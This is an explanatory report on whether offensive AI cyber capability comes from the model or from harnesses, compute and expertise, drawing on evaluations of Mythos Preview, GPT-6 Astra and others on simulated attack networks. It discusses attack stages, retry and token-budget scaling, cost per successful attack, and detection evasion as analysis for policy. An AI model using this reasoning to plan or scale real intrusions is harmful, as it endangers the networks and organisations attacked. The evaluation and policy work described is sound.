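# Does dangerous AI capability lie in base models or in the tools and expertise around them?

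## The question and the parts of an AI-assisted attack

AI models can now find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them, but specialists disagree about how much of that ability lies in the model itself. On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that it would not make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Only about fifty organisations, most of them makers or maintainers of critical software, got access, under a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within days Stanislav Fort, founder of the security firm AISLE, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the lasting advantage lies in "the system, not the model". He had found that small, cheap models could recover much of the published analysis once someone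 had given them the right piece of code.

The disagreement matters for policy because restricting access to single models works only to the extent that the capability lies in the model. Such restrictions are the main policy tool now used against offensive AI, as Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*.

### Models, harnesses and the other inputs

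A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. During training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error to improve the next output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

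A lighter phase of further training then adapts the model to its uses. Machine-learning researchers often use "base model" to mean the model before that phase. In this report's question, the term means the finished model as its developer delivers it, without the software and people around it.

Inference means running a trained model. It also uses computing power, and users can buy more of it. A model that works through a problem at length, or makes a thousand attempts, often gets further than one that answers at once. Engineers often measure this inference compute in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and produces.

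On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model instructions and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a command, the harness runs it, feeds the result back to the model as new text, and repeats this until a stopping rule applies. Many engineers also call this software a "scaffold", but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop. A model in a harness is an agent, so a test of an agent tests both the model and the harness, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states.

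The Mythos Preview results came from a simple harness, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and let it read, run and debug the program without further guidance. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then each examined one file, starting with those rated most likely, and a final copy checked whether the reported bugs were real and worth attention.

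Who can use a model, and who can monitor that use, depends on where its weights are. A closed model's weights stay on computers that the developer controls or supervises, and customers send requests that the developer can log, refuse or cut off. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them.

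An attack also draws on ready-made tools, human skill and organisation, which have little to do with AI. The tools include exploit kits, which let a buyer use exploits without being able to write them. Organisation means the staff, money, servers and accounts that keep an operation going. Fort offers a comparable list for security work in general, as a production function, which is a rule relating inputs to output. The inputs are the intelligence in each token, the number of tokens per dollar, the number of tokens per second, and the security expertise in the harness and the organisation that runs it. In AISLE's experience the last three matter as much as the first and sometimes more. AISLE's business is building such systems and Anthropic's is building models, so both have an interest in which inputs are thought to matter most.

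### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a criminal group wants to break into a manufacturer's network, copy its files, lock the originals and demand a ransom. Security specialists divide such an operation into stages. The best-known scheme, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses it to sort more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks. Five broader steps are enough to show where each input is used.

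The group needs a way in, often through a flaw in software that the manufacturer runs. If the flaw is already public and the manufacturer has not installed the fix, the group can find it mostly by reading, and attackers have used AI to look up such flaws. A zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, is much harder to find and can take an expert months. Much of the capability needed to find one can come from the weights and the inference compute. Carlini and colleagues searched the operating system OpenBSD with a thousand runs of Mythos Preview for under $20,000 in total. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The wider search also relied on older software and human skill. A standard error detector separated real memory faults from imagined ones, and Anthropic paid professional security contractors to check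 reports before it passed them on.

After finding a flaw, the group still has to build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. This step can fail even when the search for a flaw succeeds. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program that keeps the virtual machines of different cloud customers apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it. In other cases, the model needed hardly any skill from the user. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set it to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks was a primary reason for its limited release. The criminal group may not need to do any of this itself, because underground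 marketplaces sell packaged AI tools and AI-generated ransomware to people who could not have made them.

The group then has to enter the network. It can deliver its exploit to the target, which requires servers to attack from and some knowledge of the target's systems. It can also send a phishing message, a false message that tricks an employee into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Phishing is among the most common ways in, and a group that gets a working password this way needs neither the flaw nor the exploit. A model helps by gathering facts about the staff and making the message more persuasive, and Rodriguez and colleagues found attackers using AI for both.

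The first machine the group breaks into is rarely its real target, so it then looks for administrators' accounts, takes over more machines, keeps a hidden channel open to its own servers and tries not to set off alarms. Human operators do this with standard tools and a good deal of judgement. A model can do it only through a harness that carries commands and results back and forth over many steps, and long sequences use up inference compute. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The result applies to small, weakly defended networks, a condition that The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* repeats.

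Finally, the group copies the files, encrypts the originals and demands payment. Models can pick out the sensitive documents in a large collection and automate the copying. The group still needs people, accounts and contacts to negotiate with the victim and turn the payment into spendable money, and a better model probably replaces few of those.

Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive-security experts at Google what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak and Equifax data breach. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. Preparing the malicious code accounted for the largest share of an attack's cost, about 36% on average, followed by reconnaissance at 19%. Carrying out the final objective took about 18%, or 11% if the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 is excluded. Installing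 the malicious code and keeping contact with it together accounted for less than 10%.

By these numbers, AI could save the most time early in an attack. But they measure a professional's working days, and an amateur may never get past a stage that a professional finishes quickly.

### Three different questions

Someone who asks which input makes an attack powerful may want to know which input explains a test result. An experimenter answers that by changing one input while holding the rest fixed, and measuring how much the result changes.

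The person may instead want to know which input an attacker cannot do without. In that case, whether an input can be replaced matters more than how much it contributes. An exploit can contribute more than anything else to a break-in and still be no obstacle to the attacker if it is for sale.

A government also wants to know which input it can control. That depends on how many people make the input, how easily others can copy it, and whether anybody would notice it changing hands.

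Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and set an open-weight model to find them. The model was tiny by current standards, with 1.2 billion parameters (roughly, individual weights). In a full harness, with pattern-matching rules, hand-written test inputs and an error detector, the system found all nine. Without the handmade parts, the same model triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two. On this program, the harness therefore explains the result. Pattern-matching and hand-written inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and the one finding that the team credited to the model duplicated what another component had found. The team had tuned the harness against these flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other software.

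Even so, an attacker might not need that harness. It took months of work by people who knew the common types of flaw, but once such people publish a harness, others can copy it. A lone amateur with no published harness would need a much stronger model to make up for their lack of skill. Riegler and colleagues argue that state-backed groups and organised criminals already have people who can build a harness.

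A government would have few ways to control the system in this experiment. Nobody can recall the model's weights, and anyone with the expertise can write and share a harness. The law does not clearly cover harnesses either. Under European Commission guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses no training compute. Governments can more easily control the training of new frontier models, because it depends on huge numbers of chips. The easiest input to control is therefore the weights of a large model before release, and this system did not need them.

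Part of the April dispute comes from mixing up these questions and from mixing up stages of the attack. Anthropic was deciding who should get a model that could build exploits. Fort wrote mainly about defenders who need to find and fix flaws, and granted that building exploits may depend more on the strongest models. Both could be right, but they still disagree about finding flaws. On that point, the essay *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* objects that AISLE gave its models a far easier task than Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which had to find the suspicious code itself.

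### The contrast with biology

Nearly everything in the ransom attack happens on computers. A model in a harness can carry out a step, see immediately whether it worked, and try again, even a thousand times if the budget allows. The resulting exploit is a file that anyone can copy.

People do the last steps of making a biological weapon by hand. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but somebody still has to obtain materials and equipment and make the procedures work. This depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down and usually learn through practice or from a colleague. A model trained on text may have little of it to pass on.

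The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effect of such material barriers difficult to assess. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This uncertainty makes biology the main comparison for hacking, since it is where we can study how much a capable model adds when a person has to finish the job because no harness can.

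## Complementary assets and the problem of dividing credit

Long before AI, economists studied inventions that need something else to succeed. In a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece asked why firms that invent something important so often lose the profits to others. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, uses the British company EMI as an example. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and the company brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed far more training and servicing than EMI could provide. General Electric and Technicare could provide both, and the scanner's essential features were easy to copy. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. The collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover in 1979, the same year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the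 invention.

Training and servicing were complementary assets, the other things an invention needs to yield results. Teece sorts these assets by how they and the invention depend on each other. A generic asset doesn't need to be tailored to the invention, like most of the equipment for making running shoes. A specialised asset depends on the invention, or the invention depends on it, but not both. A cospecialised asset and the invention depend on each other. For example, Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops equipped for it, and those shops needed the engine.

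Who profits then depends on how easily others can copy the invention and how scarce the complement is. An inventor with a strong patent or a well-kept secret has time to buy or build any missing complement. If copying is easy, anyone can enter the business when the complement is generic, but when it is scarce, its owner can take most of the profit, conceivably all of it. Cardiac pacemakers, for instance, were easy to imitate, so the firms with the best access to specialised marketing were the most successful.

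In an AI-assisted attack, the model corresponds to the invention. Rented servers, debuggers and throwaway email accounts are generic complements. A harness tuned to one model's behaviour is specialised, because it loses much of its value without that model, while the model can run in other harnesses. If the developer also trains the model inside that harness, the two become cospecialised. For an attack on a factory, the scarce complement may be a person who knows the factory's control equipment. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up the equivalent of patent protection. Many groups then hold the same model, and the advantage passes to those with the tools or expertise that the model lacks.

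Fort's claim that the lasting advantage lies in the system is an argument of this kind. It is about who will keep an advantage in AI security once several good models are on sale, so it could be right even if better models account for most of the recent progress.

The analogy fails in two places. First, Teece's firms have to sell something, but an attacker does not. A spy agency that wants the contents of one network has no customers and no profits to share with the owner of a bottleneck, and criminals do not respect patents. (Ransomware is closer to Teece's case, since specialists there do sell to one another.) Second, software is easy to copy. EMI could not duplicate General Electric's service staff, but anyone who obtains a harness can have it working within minutes. Specialised software may therefore stay scarce only until the first leak, while trained people and physical equipment stay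 scarce for years.

### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes, as the term is used here, if having more of one makes the other less valuable. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, traces the definition of complements to the economist Francis Edgeworth. The inputs to an attack include both complements and substitutes.

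Suppose a group can enter a network either with an exploit, which works with probability p, or with a stolen password, which works with probability q. If the two chances are independent, the group gets in with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

If the exploit and the password each have a 50% chance of working, P is 75%. The two are substitutes, because the password would add 50 percentage points on its own but adds only 25 for a group that already has the exploit.

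Now suppose that the group must get in, with probability p, and then also take over an administrator's account, with probability q. The chances multiply:

P = p × q.

Raising q from 50% to 100% adds 25 points if p is 50%, and 45 points if p is 90%, so skill at entering and skill at taking over accounts are complements. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work with AI using a stricter form of complementarity, which economists call a Leontief structure. In this structure, output depends only on the input in shortest supply, so improving any other input adds nothing.

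Teece (2018) objects that a production function assumes a fixed list of inputs and a technology that every firm knows, whereas innovation changes both. The objection applies to these formulas too, because a model that writes good software can help write its own harness. But the formulas still help explain why there is often no single answer to how much of an attack is due to the model.

### Splitting 80 points between two inputs

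In a hypothetical example, a tester runs a weak model and a strong model, each in a bare harness and in a full one, and records how often each combination completes an attack.

| | Bare harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0% | 5% |
| Strong model | 20% | 80% |

Going from the worst combination to the best raises success from 0% to 80%, and there are two correct ways to calculate how much of that gain came from the model and how much from the harness. If the tester upgrades the model first, success rises to 20%, so the model seems to contribute 20 percentage points and the harness the other 60. If the tester upgrades the harness first, success rises to 5%, so the harness seems to contribute 5 points and the model the other 75.

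The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing credit in such cases by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. This average, called the Shapley value, is (20 + 75) / 2 = 47.5 points for the model and (60 + 5) / 2 = 32.5 for the harness. It has a strong mathematical claim to fairness because it is the only rule that always distributes exactly the total, gives nothing to an input that never changes the result, treats interchangeable inputs alike and gives consistent answers when two problems are added together. But in this example the model alone adds 20 points and the harness alone adds 5, so the remaining 55 appear only when both are present. The Shapley value splits those 55 points equally, although nothing in the attack corresponds to that split.

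The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this objection about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974; reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). We can count the bricks each man has laid if both lay bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin calls it "absurd" to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. He also warns against using a cause's share of the variation to judge what an intervention can change. Differences in a trait can be entirely genetic in one population, yet a simple change of environment can alter the trait completely.

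Shares also depend on the tester's baseline. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the Shapley value to divide an AI agent's success among its planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. They tested all 16 combinations, using a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, to run the modules they had not upgraded. Their results therefore measure improvement over Llama 3 8B. In the invented table, suppose the weak model improves until it scores 15% in the bare harness and 60% in the full one. The strong model and the full harness are unchanged and still score 80% together, but the strong model's Shapley value falls from 47.5 points to 12.5 because the weak model it is compared with has improved.

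Harnesses have many parts that interact. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) computes Shapley values over all 32 combinations of five harness components, and finds that the interference among components reverses between a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. A component's share of the credit with one model may not predict its share with another very well. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) varies the model and the harness separately on a fixed set of tasks, and reports that few studies vary them separately.

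Epidemiologists have a better method for prevention, which is to calculate, for each cause, the share of cases that removing it would prevent. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer of 12 cases per 100,000 person-years among people who both smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, and 4 among those who only smoke. Without smoking, 9 of the 12 cases would not occur, so 75% are attributable to smoking. Without drinking, 8 would not occur, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some cases need both causes, and removing either one prevents them.

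By the same reasoning, removing the strong model in the original table prevents 75 of every 80 successful attacks, or 94%. Removing the full harness prevents 60 of the 80, or 75%. A government can use both figures without dividing the credit between the model and the harness.

Rothman and Greenland also explain why two competent observers might disagree about the main cause. Some fowl develop yellow shanks if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees only one strain turn yellow and concludes that the cause is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the cause is diet. Similarly, a developer that puts each new model into the same simple harness will see the model make the difference, while a firm that keeps improving its harness and runs it with whatever models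 are on sale will credit the harness. In the April dispute, Anthropic was roughly in the developer's position and AISLE in the firm's.

### Long chains of steps

A complete attack has many more than two parts, and one failure can end it. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, analysed production of this kind. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, its O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. In the model, expected output is proportional to the product of the quality of every task. If n steps each succeed with probability q, and each step's success is independent of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability

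P = qⁿ.

The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. An attacker would complete all 32 about 3% of the time at 90% reliability per step, 19% at 95%, and 52% at 98%. Cutting the failure rate per step from 10% to 2% makes the whole attack about fifteen times as likely to succeed. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts would correspond to about 96% reliability per step, though ten attempts give only a rough estimate. A modest improvement in a model can therefore look like a sudden jump when the test is a long attack.

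Because the probabilities multiply, the steps are also complements. Suppose an attacker raises the chance of success at one step from 50% to 98%. If the other 31 steps each succeed 98% of the time, the improvement adds about 26 percentage points to the chance of overall success. If they each succeed 90% of the time, it adds less than 2.

The assumption of independence matters. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human-equivalent work could explain why AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks. An agent that completes half of all three-hour tasks would then complete about 80% of one-hour tasks. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed mathematically that the data behind that conclusion cannot establish it.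 If tasks differ in difficulty, the long tasks that agents still complete are disproportionately the easy ones, so the average risk seems to fall even when the risk is constant within each task.

Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally hard when it belongs to a longer task. In four experiments with two open-weight models, Zhao doubled the number of steps, and accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared fell every time. The longer version also gave the models longer lists to read, which Zhao estimates accounted for the largest single part of the drop on both models, though only about half of it on one. The task was synthetic and unrelated to hacking, but the result is a reason to doubt that 98% reliability in short exercises would hold across a 32-step attack.

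Differences between targets, by contrast, raise an attacker's average success rate. Suppose that half of all networks are easy, with 98% reliability per step, and half are hard, with 82%. The average is still 90%, but an attacker who tries both kinds equally often succeeds about 26% of the time instead of 3%, almost entirely on the easy networks. An attacker who can choose the easy networks succeeds even more often.

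Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. This assumption often fails in hacking. Fort argues that a thousand adequate detectives looking everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. Within the same attack, Fort can be right about the search for flaws, where one success among many attempts is enough if somebody can recognise it with little effort, and Kremer can be right about a chain of steps that must all work. Retries can still help in a chain if a failure does no damage. If each step is 90% reliable, one independent retry per step raises that to 99%, and raises success over 32 steps from 3% to about 72%. But a failed step may set off an alarm inside a defended network, or use up weeks and materials in a laboratory.

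Late failures also waste the most work. In a variant of Kremer's model where tasks are done in sequence and a mistake destroys everything done so far, the best workers end up on the last stages. For the same reason, attackers may keep skilled people on the late steps of an operation, even though the Google specialists estimate that much of the labour is in the early ones.

### Scarcity, replacement and control

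How much a restriction reduces successful attacks depends on two numbers that the Shapley value does not contain. One is how far an attacker's success falls when they have to use the next-best alternative. The other is the fraction of attackers whom the restriction really keeps from the input. As a simple formula,

reduction = fraction kept out × (success with the input − success with the alternative).

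In the original table, attackers with the strong model and the full harness succeed 80% of the time. If every attacker would otherwise have both, a restriction that keeps the strong model from nine attackers in ten reduces average success by 67.5 percentage points, because those attackers are left with the weak model, which succeeds 5% of the time with the full harness. A ban on the harness might keep it from only one attacker in ten, because the rest can copy it. Average success would then fall by 6 points, although the harness has a Shapley value of 32.5. If an open-weight model that succeeds 60% of the time with the full harness became available, the first restriction would still keep the strong model from nine attackers in ten, but it would reduce average success by only 18 points.

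Policymakers need to know which input is scarce, how easily attackers can replace it and whether anyone can withhold it. An input can have one of these properties without the others. Good judgement inside an unfamiliar network may be the scarcest input, but nobody can withhold it from a person who already has it. A developer can withhold the weights of a new model before release, but cannot stop a rival from training a similar one. Teece observed that a firm can rarely get exclusive control of a specialised asset without the cooperation of government.

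A criminal group also does not necessarily need a human expert for a step where experts still outperform models. Demirer and colleagues find that a firm may sensibly give AI a step that people do better, because an unbroken chain of AI steps can cost less overall. A criminal group could make the same choice.

The answers change as inputs become easier to get. While attackers have only weak models, the full harness in the table adds 5 points. Once everyone has the strong model, the same harness adds 60. If somebody then publishes the harness, every group reaches 80%, and any advantage has to come from something else, such as access to targets or people who can launder the ransom. Shapley shows the same shift with gloves in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). A pair is worth a dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and one right glove,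 each owner's value is 50 cents. With one left glove and eight right ones, the left glove's owner gets 89 cents and each of the others gets little more than one cent, although a pair still needs one of each.

*Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who argues that when automation makes some steps of a job cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb add that workers can then concentrate their time on the remaining tasks. For an attacking team, automating the routine steps could therefore also improve the steps that people still do by hand.

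This shift may already be happening in the search for software flaws. Fort's company gave six models a function from the FreeBSD operating system, three times with a known flaw and three times with the flaw fixed. All six found the flaw every time. Only one model recognised the fixed version as safe in all three runs, and three models reported a flaw in it every time. If small models can spot suspicious code for a few cents, the scarce input becomes a reliable way to tell real flaws from false alarms.

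## The model and its inference compute, with the harness held fixed

A tester can find out how much the model contributes to an attack by running different models in the same harness, with the same target and the same number of tokens for each. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It tested them on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, and published the results in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

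### Seven models on one simulated network

The larger range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. The attacker starts with a foothold inside it and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. This would take a human expert about 14 hours by the study's estimate, though AISI has since given a figure of 20. The smaller range has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a plant.

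*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reuses data from The Last Ones and describes a simple harness that gives the model a command line and a way to run short programs. When the record of a run gets too long, the harness has the model write a summary, which replaces the older part of the record (compaction). The model receives feedback on whether it has completed the whole attack, but not on partial progress.

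With a budget of 10 million tokens per run, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven models, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Since both had the same budget, the extra eight steps are due to the change of model, at least in this kind of harness.

The best single run, with a larger budget, completed 22 of the 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours, so the remaining ten steps made up more than half the work. On the industrial range, even the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

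### Mythos Preview and its successors

Mythos Preview completed the full attack in The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The model could not complete the industrial range, but it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

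OpenAI caught up within weeks. Its GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Soon afterwards, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed it in three of ten. It also reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a copy of the weights from later in the model's development) had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

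Success counts from ten attempts are imprecise. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had nine successes between them, those successes would split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time. A difference of one success, as between GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview, is no evidence that either is better. The average number of steps is a steadier measure because it includes failed runs too.

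AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no weak route planted for the attacker to find, and security experts reviewed its design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could discover and exploit a way through such a network by itself.

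AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven completed runs (a fault in the testing infrastructure cut a twelfth short). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

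Besides applying known techniques, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. It makes the inputs slightly harder to separate, because a model that makes its own tools during the attack needs fewer of them from a harness or a seller.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that make public versions of the models refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but their access was roughly what an attacker has after taking over a first machine. The network was also smaller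 than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

These conditions make the success rates a poor predictor of how an attack on a real company would go. They matter less for comparing the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without safeguards and still failed. AISI notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its limited budget may explain part of the difference.

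The same two generations scored much closer together on shorter exercises. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, measured average success in simulated network attacks at 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. For finding and exploiting flaws, the figures were 85% and 100%. Small gaps in single skills can grow into the difference between never and always succeeding over a long attack, because the probabilities multiply. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports almost no improvement in evading detection, where the older model succeeded 51% of the time and the newer one 52%. That skill matters most when someone is monitoring the network, and nobody was doing so on Zero Energy. Irregular also did not see GPT-6 Astra succeed against fully hardened targets.

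### Two models on the same exploits

A cyber range tests many skills at once, but Anthropic compared two of its models on just one, building exploits. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs the programs in web pages. Anthropic gave these flaws back to the model and asked it to write a working exploit for each and prove that the exploit could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits.

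In April 2026 Anthropic reran the experiment as a benchmark for Mythos Preview. The model built working exploits in 181 of 250 runs (72%), compared with 1% or less for Opus 4.6. It gained partial control of the program in another 29 runs. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the first set of runs was an exploration and the second a formal benchmark, but this difference in procedure is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The target also lacked some of the defences of a complete browser.

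A second benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. All the models that Anthropic lists could trigger the flaws, and Mythos Preview ran code of its own choice on 21 of them. No other model did this in the standard harness, and only one other listed model did it at all, on two flaws, using a proprietary harness. So on this task, a better harness closed very little of the gap between a weaker model and Mythos Preview.

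The lead was short. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit building. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models perform about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Longer runs and repeated attempts

The weights of a model can stay the same while its results improve, if the user pays for more inference compute. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes two ways of spending it. In serial use, a single run goes on for longer, which gives the model room to explore, notice a mistake and go back. In parallel use, the model makes several separate attempts. For n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the earlier formula for two ways into a network becomes

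P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At Mythos Preview's original 30% success rate on The Last Ones, three attempts would give about a 66% chance of at least one complete attack, and five would give about 83%. These figures assume that a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged, which is true of a simulated network that the tester can reset.

For serial use there is no such neat derivation, only a pattern in the measurements. AISI and Irregular each ran a selection of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens per attempt:

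S(t) ≈ a + b log₂ t,

where S is the success rate, t is the number of tokens, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds the same b percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI illustrates the effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. To reach 50%, the same model would need about 650 million tokens if the relation held that far. Later gains each take several times as many tokens as the first ones. The relation must eventually break down, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

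On The Last Ones, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. This percentage seems to be relative to the number of steps completed at the smaller budget, since Opus 4.6's 9.8 steps plus 59% is 15.6, close to the 16 that AISI later gave for the larger budget. To get this gain, an operator only has to raise the token limit and pay for the extra tokens, and *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* points out that this requires no technical sophistication.

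These numbers allow a rough comparison between adding inference compute and using a better model. Opus 4.6 completed about six more steps when given ten times as many tokens. Replacing it with Mythos Preview, at 100 million tokens, also added about six steps. If the logarithmic relation continued, someone with only Opus 4.6 could match Mythos Preview's average by using around a billion tokens per run. It may well not continue, since a model can reach a step that it cannot do with any number of tokens. But over some range, more inference compute can substitute for a better model, and a law that counts only training compute would miss this.

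The runs cost little. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular limited its runs to 1,000 turns (rounds of the control loop) instead of limiting tokens. It paid under $1 on average for easier tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones and close to $100 for a few.

An attacker has to pay for failures too, so Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in twenty succeeds, a success costs $200. When the budget per run is very small, hardly any runs succeed, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens only prolong runs in which the model has already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern in their data. An attacker short of money would set the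 budget near the point where the cost per success is lowest, while a spy agency that wants one particular network might spend far more per run.

### A controlled comparison

AISI collected these results at different times and on different sets of models. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute, ran a more controlled experiment. They tested three successive models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, with the same harness, prompts and token limits. Each model tried each task five times with the harness grading every answer, and five times with the harness only acknowledging that the model had answered. The model could then revise its answer or try something else.

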